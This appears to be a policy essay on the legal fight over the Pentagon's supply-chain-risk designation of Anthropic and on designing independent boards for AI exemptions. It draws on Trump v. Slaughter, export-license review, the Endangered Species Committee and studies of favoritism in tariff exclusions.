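The panel agreed to hear the case quickly. At the argument on May 19, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", Courthouse News reported. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

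### Judge Katsas's opinion

Katsas wrote the September 25 opinion for himself and Rao. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the reasoning. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority read those words as not requiring a bad motive, and Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic decides through training what each version of Claude will refuse to do. On the majority's reading, if it trains Claude to refuse tasks that the military wants done, it manipulates the product and denies a function.

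This reasoning also answers Anthropic's point that it cannot alter a deployed model. Katsas wrote that the military needs new versions and cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

Anthropic objected that the department had claimed urgency to skip the advance notice that the 2018 act normally requires. The majority held that any error was harmless. On March 19 the department sent Anthropic a second notice with its supporting materials, the company replied, and on June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider. But he had publicly called the decision "final" in February and had defended it in two courts by June, so his refusal is weak evidence of how he would have treated the same arguments before he had committed himself.

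The majority held that due process allowed the department to exclude Anthropic before hearing from it, because the department needed to move quickly. It also accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" with Claude rather than examine every contractor's use of the model, a review that would have been slow and uncertain.

Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's answer to the retaliation claim. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he saw no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had hired it anyway. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and negotiations continued. Hegseth acted only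 after Anthropic refused the contract term. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post because the post was mostly about that refusal.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it in section 4713, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She read it to cover only deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Because she thought the statute did not authorize the exclusion, she did not decide whether it was retaliation.

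Frazier, who had defended the administration's voluntary review of models in May, also thinks the majority read the law too broadly. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to narrower threats.

The majority's reading would cover many suppliers, because every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests and so "manipulates" its product in this sense. The secretary must still find that a particular product creates a national-security risk, but this requirement is a weak limit if judges defer to the finding as heavily as the majority did.

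### Why the results differed

The two courts disagreed partly because they applied statutes with different wording. Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, which refers to adversaries and subversion, so the same facts could satisfy one statute's definition and fail the other's. But the wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed about the First Amendment and due process, because both applied the same constitutional guarantees.

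Lin also had more to review, including Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, which both went far beyond any military need. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713, which leaves contractors free to use Claude on work for other customers.

Michael's memorandum was central in both cases, but the courts considered different evidence alongside it. Lin admitted Michael's friendly email of March 4 as evidence of bad faith, and used a declaration from Anthropic's head of public sector to understand the technology. The D.C. Circuit relied on the exchange that followed the second notice.

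The burden of proof also differed. In California the government had to show that it would have acted even without Anthropic's speech, while in Washington Anthropic had to show that its speech caused the exclusion. The difference matters when officials have mixed motives. In his February 26 statement, Amodei both refused a contract term and publicly criticized the government. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had criticized military AI for years without punishment until it refused the term, while Lin reasoned that it had kept the same limits for two years without punishment until the dispute became public.

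A policy change that January gives Katsas's account some support. Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, so limits that officials had tolerated now conflicted with a general rule. Lin's account better explains why Michael listed press coverage among the security risks, and why the punishment extended to companies with no military work. The evidence fits a mixture of the two accounts. Anthropic probably would have lost its Pentagon business over the refusal alone, and its public criticism probably made the sanctions broader.

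Finally, the judges disagreed about how much proof the military needed. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she wanted a concrete reason to think Anthropic might sabotage its models. Katsas and Rao would let Hegseth act on a loss of trust. Party loyalty does not fully explain the split, since the first President Bush appointed Henderson.

### Whether the military must trust its supplier

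The government's best argument, which does not depend on sabotage, is that a commander who plans an operation around software needs to know it will work, and a supplier with its own views on military ethics makes that less certain. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company also raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about Claude's part in the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the company suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but a commander could still reasonably prefer another supplier.

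Cancelling Anthropic's own contract would have left Claude inside products that other companies sell to the military. An exclusion under section 4713 covers those products too.

The argument that the designation was retaliatory starts with the department's having little need for these powers. Lawfare wrote that "the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. Lin pointed to ordinary procurement rules that restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has barred. Michael's memorandum did not explain why such measures would fail.

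The need for a reliable supplier justifies refusing to buy Claude, and perhaps ordering other contractors to keep it out of their Pentagon work, but not banning all business between Anthropic and military contractors or barring agencies with no military role from using Claude. In March, Lin gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which could not have used Claude to design its website.

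### Appeals and the request for rehearing

The two rulings leave Claude out of Pentagon work but let other agencies use it. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit panel delayed the effect of its judgment. The delay did not help Anthropic, because the court had never suspended the designation.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed in support. The full court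 has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November.

In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction in April, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios expected the government to appeal the August judgment too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). If the Ninth Circuit upholds Lin's retaliation finding and the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take the dispute.

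### Written reasons and notice

Lin could test the designation because Congress had specified what Hegseth had to put in writing. The duty to discuss less intrusive measures was the most useful, since she could compare his letters with the statute and see what was missing. The date of Michael's memorandum showed that the reasons came after the decision. Lin also found a plain violation of the regulation that named the under secretary for intelligence. That rule is useful because a neutral official might have questioned a memorandum written by the contract's negotiator.

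The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* argues that Congress added similar standards, and a route to court, to section 4713 in order to limit the power to exclude. Those duties protected Anthropic less well. According to Anthropic's brief (2026), the company received the notice on March 4 but the determination only on March 19, so it had to sue before seeing the reasons. The majority then excused the lack of an earlier exchange of arguments because one took place later. An AI statute could avoid this by making a restriction void unless officials send their reasons first, with a narrow exception for emergencies.

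Officials can also learn from these cases how to hide retaliation. Much of the retaliation finding rested on what Hegseth posted and Michael wrote, and an official who wants to punish a critic next time can leave the press coverage out of the memorandum. Officials can easily supply general reasons after the fact, so specific questions work better. A law could require them to say, for example, whether other suppliers pose the same risk and why they are treating this one differently. Such a law would have made the Pentagon address in March what its lawyers later conceded in court, that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

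## Independent boards and interagency committees

Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, was also negotiating the company's contract. Congress can prevent an official with a stake in the outcome from deciding alone by giving the decision to a board whose members must agree. It has created dozens of such bodies since 1887 and made many of them partly independent of the president. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against the legal protection most of them relied on.

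### What makes a board independent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, is a typical independent board. Five commissioners share its powers, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They serve seven-year terms that end in different years, so a new president inherits commissioners chosen by earlier presidents. Until 2026, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a limit known as for-cause protection.

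A board's independence also depends on its funding and staff. The Federal Reserve funds itself from its financial operations, while the FTC needs an appropriation from Congress every year. A board without its own analysts has to rely on the departments it is supposed to check.

Some boards have operated independently by custom alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch has pointed out that the Securities and Exchange Commission's statute had no clause barring presidents from firing commissioners without cause, though presidents generally behaved as if it did. A president can also influence a protected board without firing anyone. The president chooses the FTC's chair, and a 2025 executive order extended White House review of major rules to many independent agencies.

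### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials but not how the president may remove them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that President Wilson could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because a president who must execute the laws needs to control the officials who help. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Franklin Roosevelt, who had fired an FTC commissioner over policy differences. The justices reasoned that the FTC did work for Congress and the courts and exercised no part of the executive power.

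Congress then created one protected commission after another. The Court began to narrow the exception in 2010, and in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) it held that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the problem by making the bureau a multimember agency.

That option lasted six years. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, held the FTC's for-cause clause unconstitutional and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

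Roberts's majority opinion gives three reasons the FTC exercises executive power: it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court. In the majority's view, any agency that enforces a law against private parties also exercises executive power. A board that decided which AI labs may release or export a model would fit that description, so Congress could no longer protect its members from removal.

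### What protection remains

The ruling directly covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of other commissions at will. The justices left several kinds of body for later cases or treated them separately.

- The Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the early national banks, which no president fully controlled. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court ruled for Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls it narrow, because it rested on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case.
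- Specialized courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, raise what the government's own lawyer called a different set of questions.
- Bodies that only investigate and report may be assisting Congress instead of exercising executive power. The majority wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions.
- Lower-ranking officials whom a department head appoints may still have some protection, but the opinion did not address them explicitly.

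AI permissions have little in common with monetary policy, so a new licensing board could not plausibly claim the Federal Reserve's exception. A body that only studied and reported on permissions would have a much better chance.

### Accountability to voters and distance from the president

The majority argued that voters choose the president and need to know whom to blame when the government misuses its power. If a commissioner may defy the president, the president can deny responsibility and the voters cannot remove the commissioner. Roberts drew on Alexander Hamilton's warning that several executives sharing power tend to hide one another's faults. He also argued that protecting board members from the president does not take politics out of a board, because it often makes them more dependent on Congress.

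Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered that some decisions should rest on judgment and expertise, not on who is "disfavored or owed a favor" by those in office. She noted that Congress and presidents of both parties had created commissions of this kind for 140 years. The Court had observed in *Humphrey's Executor* that an official who can be fired at another person's whim will rarely act independently of that person.

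Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. Congress had given independent agencies wide powers, perhaps because it expected them to stay independent. The president now controls all of them. Gorsuch imagined a business out of favor with the White House that survives an investigation by one agency and then faces a hostile rule from another. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) calls this concurrence the starkest account of the decision's consequences and faults the majority for ignoring them.

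The majority's argument is strongest for AI exemptions that the public can see, because voters cannot hold a president responsible for a private letter to one lab if they never hear about it. Since Congress can no longer use job protection to keep officials independent of the president, it has to rely more on publicity and procedure.

### A privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews how the government's counterterrorism programs affect Americans' privacy. Its five seats carry staggered six-year terms, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. It advises and reports but does not regulate. In January 2025 Trump removed its Democratic members, including Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. Only Beth Williams, a Republican who had served in the Justice Department during Trump's first term, remained.

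Although the board's statute does not list grounds for removal, Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May 2025 that the firings were illegal. He reasoned that unlimited power to fire members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order during the government's appeal. Two of the three judges were Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who later formed the majority against Anthropic. The court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). The case was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with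 the fired members.

The board cannot act without a quorum of three members. LeBlanc said in Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that Williams could therefore issue statements in her own name but no board reports or guidance. Williams disagreed. In October 2024, while the board still had a quorum, it had adopted a policy that lets its professional staff keep producing reports and publish them as long as one member remains.

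The staff used that policy to produce a report on Section 702, the law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The board released the report on April 2, 2026, and its title page lists Williams as the only member. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, who told people not to "fall for" a report from a board that Trump had purged. A spokesperson replied that the staff had followed rules set by the full board.

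A policy meant to keep the board working let it publish an official report that no Democratic member had reviewed. A stricter quorum rule would have stopped the report and left Congress with no analysis. The report may well be sound, but readers can no longer infer that from the board's approval, because nobody was there to dissent.

Removal can also empty a board completely. Days after *Slaughter*, Trump removed every remaining member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission, which sets voluntary standards for voting machines (Blacksberg (2026), in *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*). Career staff could continue daily work, but the vacancies could affect decisions on technology and standards, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms*. If a law let only such a commission grant AI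 exemptions, emptying it would freeze every application. If the law instead returned that power to the Commerce secretary whenever the commission lacked a quorum, a president could bypass the commission by firing its members.

### Export licenses and the four departments

The government already spreads some AI decisions across departments. When a company applies to BIS for an export license, the departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets out how they settle disagreements.

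| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Commerce sends the application to the other departments | 9 days |
| Review | Each department recommends approval or denial; silence counts as no objection | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce official, after hearing the departments | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
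| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| President | The president alone | 5 days to appeal |

The periods add up to 90 days. A department that loses at one stage can appeal to the next, but a political appointee has to sign the appeal, so departments appeal only cases that matter to them. For example, if Defense objects to a chip sale that the Operating Committee's chair wants to approve, it can force a vote among the assistant secretaries, where Commerce has only one vote.

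Applicants have much less recourse than departments, which alone can escalate a dispute. A refused exporter can appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS, the bureau that refused the license.

Commerce did not use this process for Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary, told a House committee in July 2026 that BIS needs formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy for a license but not for an is-informed letter (S&P Global). He also said that assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kessler is right that the 1995 order covers license applications and not letters, but the ECRA section that the letter cited has its own interagency process.

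This is backwards for a check on power, because three other departments could have reviewed an application from Anthropic to give one Canadian customer access to Fable 5, while Commerce could cut off every foreign customer on its own. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler described the restrictions as a step toward objective standards across the government. He also told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary review.

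Interagency review might not have changed the decision. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the restriction on Anthropic, so his department was unlikely to object. The State Department might have asked why the letter covered citizens of allied countries, and the Energy Department, whose laboratories have their own technical staff, might have questioned the evidence. Even if overruled, these departments would have left written objections that Congress or an inspector general could find. But the president can fire every official in the process and can rewrite the 1995 order without Congress. Congress could strengthen the process by writing the review stages into ECRA and applying them to letters and exemptions.

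### The Endangered Species Committee

The Endangered Species Committee, often called the God Squad, comes closest to a board for exemptions. Congress created it in 1978 to grant exceptions to the Endangered Species Act, which bars federal agencies from authorizing projects that would probably threaten a protected species' survival. Its members are the secretaries of the interior, agriculture and the army, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and a person from each affected state. The state members share one vote, and an exemption needs five of the seven votes.

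The agency that wants the project, the governor of an affected state or a company seeking a license can apply, but only after government biologists have studied the project and looked for alternatives. The interior secretary then has 140 days to arrange a formal hearing and send the committee a report, and the committee has 30 days to vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) sets out what the members must find:

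- no reasonable alternative exists;
- the project's benefits outweigh those of the alternatives;
- the project matters to a region or the nation;
- the applicant has followed the rules in good faith.

An exemption must also include measures to limit the harm to the species. Anyone who objects has 90 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the decision.

The normal process has produced only a few decisions. In 1979, the committee exempted a Wyoming dam but refused to exempt a nearly finished dam in Tennessee. Congress then passed a law authorizing the Tennessee dam, so its supporters had to vote for it in public.

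In 1992 the Endangered Species Committee voted 5–2 to exempt 13 of 44 timber sales in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived. Environmental groups claimed that White House officials had privately pressed members to vote yes. A federal appeals court held in *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993) that nobody, including the president and the president's staff, may privately lobby members while a case is pending, because the law requires a decision on the hearing record. The government later withdrew its request for the exemption.

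This limits officials whom the president can fire, and it does not depend on for-cause protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies must carry out their work. A court that extends *Slaughter* might still object to a rule that stops a president from talking to subordinates, so Congress should require disclosure of such contacts as well as ban them.

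#### Fifteen minutes in March 2026

The committee met on March 31, 2026, for the first time since 1992, and exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico without following the usual process. Section 7(j) of the act, a clause nobody had used before, says the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the defense secretary finds one necessary for national security. According to *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (Brown, 2026), Hegseth argued that environmentalists' lawsuits threatened energy supplies while the United States was at war with Iran.

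Members met and voted to approve the exemption within 15 minutes (*An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts*, Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the law gave them no choice. Hegseth did not publish his written finding (Deceleration). The exemption covers existing leases and new ones through 2029, and each lease can last about 40 years. A year earlier, government biologists had concluded that without precautions the drilling could threaten the survival of the Rice's whale. They estimated that 51 of the whales remained.

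The government had a textual argument, since "shall" normally leaves no discretion. But the Congressional Research Service finds it unclear whether the section still requires the committee to follow the ordinary steps, and several groups have sued. Oil companies had been operating under the existing wildlife protections, and a new biological opinion in 2025 had not interrupted production, which weakens the claim of urgency.

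A similar clause would be worse in an AI law, because few oil leases raise national security questions but almost every frontier model with strong hacking abilities does. One secretary could use the clause to make the board's review a formality for any lab. If Congress wants such an exception, it should at least require the secretary to publish an unclassified summary of the reasons and have the exemption expire within weeks.

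### Expert panels, judges and Congress's auditor

Some designs leave the decision with an official but require the official to respond to someone else's judgment. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which monitors the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, publishes recommendations but cannot issue orders. The energy secretary has 45 days to accept or reject its recommendations in writing and must give reasons for a rejection. An AI panel could similarly test Lab A's safeguards and publish its advice, which the Commerce secretary could overrule only by publishing an explanation. This would make it harder to do a lab a favor, while leaving the decision with the president's administration.

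Officials can still replace the panel. In January 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency dismissed every member of its main scientific panel on air quality. Requiring outside bodies, such as the National Academies, to nominate the members would make it harder to assemble a loyal panel.

Federal judges have the strongest protection from removal, since they serve for life. Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already approve secret surveillance before it begins. Congress could similarly require Commerce to get a judge's order before it restricts a named lab's model for more than a few days. The judge could also hear from the lab, whereas the surveillance court usually hears only from the government. Judges are less suited to granting exemptions because the Constitution limits them to deciding legal disputes. They could check whether a lab meets a written standard but could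 not choose which labs serve the national interest. Congress could instead use a specialized court like the Tax Court, but *Slaughter* left open whether the judges of such a court can be protected from removal.

Congress can also use its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Only Congress can remove the head of GAO, who serves a 15-year term. For that reason, the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that this official may not execute laws, so GAO could not grant or cancel an AI exemption.

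GAO could hear complaints about exemptions. A company that loses a federal contract can already file a protest with GAO, which has 100 days to review the agency's records and recommend a remedy. Agencies may refuse, but they usually follow the recommendation, and GAO reports any refusal to Congress. If Congress extended this system to AI, Lab B could protest an exemption for Lab A, and lawyers bound to secrecy could compare the two labs' files. No existing procedure gives a competitor that opportunity. The system would work only if Commerce had to announce its exemptions.

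### An AI exemption before a seven-vote board

Suppose Congress combines several of these features in a new board with seven votes. The secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security have one vote each, as do two Senate-confirmed technical members from different parties. An exemption needs five votes, including at least one from a technical member, and lasts a year. Members must disclose any private contact about a pending case.

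Lab A applies on March 1, 2027, for an exemption from the license requirement on its newest model. The case then runs to fixed dates:

1. By March 3 the board announces the application and the criteria, which concern identity checks and resistance to jailbreaks.
2. By March 17 competitors, customers and security researchers may comment.
3. By March 31 government testers submit their results, and a hearing officer closes the record. Classified evidence goes into a sealed part that a court can read.
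4. By April 15 the members vote and publish a finding on each criterion.
5. Until May 15 a refused applicant or a direct competitor may ask the D.C. Circuit to review the decision on that record.

Suppose the tests show that Lab A's identity checks are easy to fool, but the president wants the exemption because the lab's owner is an ally. All five secretaries vote yes and both technical members vote no. The exemption would pass under the Endangered Species Committee's rule, which requires five votes of seven. That supermajority does little to check the president, who can fire all five secretaries. Under the rule here, the exemption fails because no technical member supports it.

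Lab B, whose chief executive has criticized the administration, applies with safeguards that pass every test, but the secretaries vote no. Lab B can now show a court that the board's findings contradict the test results, and how the board treated other labs with the same scores. A company refused under ECRA currently can't make that argument. A court could order the board to decide again, but that might take months. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's petition even on a fast schedule. At that pace, a petition filed on May 15 would produce a ruling on December 1.

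The president could respond by firing the technical members. No exemption could then pass, which would stop favors for Lab A but also leave Lab B under the restriction. Congress could reduce the risk to Lab B by letting any lab that passes the same published tests receive the same terms as an already exempt lab until the board can vote again. Exemptions would then depend heavily on the tests, and a badly designed test would let unsafe models through.

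### Industry influence, expertise and delay

Boards have often attracted members with ties to the companies they oversee. Gorsuch recalled that William Humphrey, whose firing led to the 1935 ruling, was a former congressman with close connections to northwestern lumber interests, which an earlier FTC investigation had embarrassed. The problem could be worse for AI because much of the knowledge about frontier models is held by people who work at a few labs or own stock in them. Strict rules on stock ownership and later employment would reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink the pool of qualified candidates. Hiring permanent technical staff and borrowing specialists from national laboratories would help more than seeking seven ideal members.

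Problems reported at BIS suggest that a new board could lack the capacity to do its work. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) on July 27 raised concerns about the bureau's staffing and slower rulemaking, and cited press reports of dysfunction and low morale. S&P Global reported that BIS had added no company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. A new board that depended on the same staff would face the same delays.

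Departments can also weaken a review body without changing its membership. In 2026 the State Department limited an internal appeals board's power to challenge the firing of employees, asserting that the secretary had the final say, according to *State Department appeals board, now with limited authority, gains new members* (Heckman, 2026). An AI statute should therefore specify whether its review board's decisions bind the Commerce secretary.

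Delay is the hardest problem to avoid. If Anthropic had applied to the hypothetical board on June 12, 2026, the vote could have come as late as July 27, almost four weeks after Commerce lifted its controls. The Congressional Research Service warns that quorum and supermajority rules can leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. The Endangered Species Committee could use a slow process because it met only a handful of times in almost 50 years. Labs release new models every few months, so a board that voted on each one would soon have a backlog. It would do better to vote on the criteria, let staff approve clearly qualifying labs within days, and hold hearings only for disputed cases.

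## What evidence shows about favoritism in exemptions

The executive has made only a handful of AI permission decisions and published few of them, so nobody can yet measure how often politics affected the outcome. Tariff exemptions offer better evidence, because companies filed tens of thousands of requests after 2018 and researchers could compare the companies that received exemptions with those that didn't. Exemptions from air-pollution rules are a more recent case.

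### Favoritism, retaliation and capture

Favoritism means granting a permission because of who the applicant is or whom it supports. If officials exempt Lab A because its owner is an ally, they have favored it even if its model is safe. An investigator can show favoritism by comparing applicants with similar cases and finding that political connections predict which ones receive permission.

Retaliation means restricting a company or refusing its request because of what it said or whom it backed. One way to show it is to find that a critic did worse than similar companies that stayed neutral, not only that allies did well. The other is to find a document that reveals the motive, as Judge Lin did with the Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic.

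Capture means that officials serve the industry they oversee, or its dominant companies, instead of the public. A captured agency may treat every applicant alike, in which case comparing applicants will not reveal the capture. Better evidence is a rule that changes after industry lobbies officials privately, an official who accepts companies' claims without checking them, or an agency that approves nearly everyone regardless of what the law requires.

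### Donations and the China tariffs

In July 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), a White House trade agency, began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods. Companies could ask it to exclude particular products. By 2020 it had received about 53,000 requests and denied 87 percent of them, according to GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2021). USTR had said it would consider harm to American interests, whether companies could buy a substitute outside China, and whether the product was strategically important to China. Each exclusion covered a product, so any importer of that product could use it.

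Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, tested whether politics also mattered. They matched the requests to publicly traded companies and found 7,015 requests with complete data, of which USTR had approved 1,022, or 14.6 percent. They collected each company's lobbying spending and the donations from its political action committee, a fund that passes employees' money to candidates. They used figures from the 2016 election, before the tariffs were announced, so that companies could not have donated to escape them. Their statistical model controlled for the company's size, profits and industry and the type of product.

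| Larger by one standard deviation | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | Up 3.94 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats | Down 3.40 percentage points |
| Lobbying spending | Up 2.15 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how much companies typically differ. For a company with the average 14.6 percent chance of approval, increasing donations to Republicans by one standard deviation would raise the chance to about 18.5 percent, and the same increase for Democrats would lower it to about 11.2 percent. Fotak and colleagues estimate that donations and lobbying produced 94 extra approvals. This net figure understates the distortion because it subtracts requests that officials refused for political reasons from those they approved for political reasons.

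The donations were small. For a company with $10 billion in assets, one standard deviation is about $60,000 in donations to Republicans and $17,500 to Democrats, while an approval raised the median company's market value by about $51 million. Such small donations may have mattered more as a sign of a company's wider political ties than as payments. Companies that hired lobbyists who worked in the Trump administration before or after lobbying also did better, but donors to Trump's inauguration did not.

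#### Other explanations

Fotak and colleagues found that the link between donations and approvals held after they tested several innocent explanations. China aimed its own tariffs at Republican areas, so officials may have wanted to protect companies there. They may also have favored industries that employ many people, or ones that happen to give to Republicans. The researchers adjusted for each possibility or left out the states or industries concerned. The lobbying result, however, stopped being statistically significant once they accounted for differences between states.

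Lobbying may also help officials decide well. Yan (2025) built a model in which companies lobby to show regulators how much a tariff would hurt, and fitted it to 50,000 requests. In the model, lobbying reduced the total economic loss from the tariffs by about 18 percent. That result depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a plausible reason why companies that lobby might deserve more approvals. It does not explain why donors to Democrats did worse, since officials cannot learn from a 2016 donation to a Democrat whether a company can buy a part outside China.

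The geographic evidence is consistent with the evidence on donations. Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg (2024), in *Section 301 and politics*, found that a 10-point higher Republican vote share in a county was associated with about a 10 percent higher probability of approval.

The official criteria also mattered, though it is hard to say how much. Fotak and colleagues report that requests for products on a list of China's strategic industries were 67 percentage points less likely to succeed, and say that officials "virtually never" approved them. But in their own summary figures, 62 percent of approved requests were for listed products, compared with 35 percent of rejected ones, so the 67-point estimate deserves little weight. A more believable estimate is that a request was 3.3 points less likely to succeed if the company could buy a substitute elsewhere, about the size of the donation effects.

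The study covers one administration and only about 13 percent of all requests. According to a Cato Institute summary, data collection is still under way on the smaller number of exclusions that the Biden administration handled. Even so, it is the strongest evidence in this field that officials have used exemptions to reward supporters and punish opponents.

GAO's findings help explain how favoritism could occur. USTR had not fully written down its internal procedures, and GAO found inconsistent reviews among the 16 case files it examined. One file did not explain the final decision. USTR also told GAO that no single factor was essential, which meant reviewers could justify almost any result. Sixteen files are too few to show how common these faults were.

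### BIS and the steel exclusions

The administration set up a separate exclusion process for its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminum. BIS, the bureau that now controls AI exports, ran it with advice from another Commerce office, the International Trade Administration (ITA). American producers could object to an exclusion request if they could supply the product themselves.

| | China tariffs | Steel and aluminum tariffs |
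|---|---|---|
| Who decided | USTR | BIS, advised by ITA |
| Requests | About 53,000 from 2018 to 2020 | 105,949 by June 2019 |
| Approval rate in the sample | 14.6 percent of 7,015 | About 89 percent of 14,671 |
| Outside oversight | Little | Commerce's inspector general |
| Link to donations or lobbying | Yes | None found |

Fotak and colleagues used the steel program as a comparison because it had more oversight, and they credit that oversight for the weaker evidence of favoritism there. Other differences could also explain it. Officials who approve nearly nine in ten requests have little room for favoritism, and it may be easier to check whether an American mill makes a certain pipe than whether a tariff will cause severe harm.

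The process was also less clean than the donation test suggests. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (October 2019) warned that BIS had reopened several approved requests after an objector asked it to, although its rules allowed no appeals. The auditors found no sign that BIS then reversed them. BIS had also tightened one of its review criteria within days of hearing from an objector, and the auditors found no evidence that companies seeking exclusions knew of the change. Over 13 months, officials held more than 100 meetings and calls with interested companies and kept no official record of the subjects discussed.

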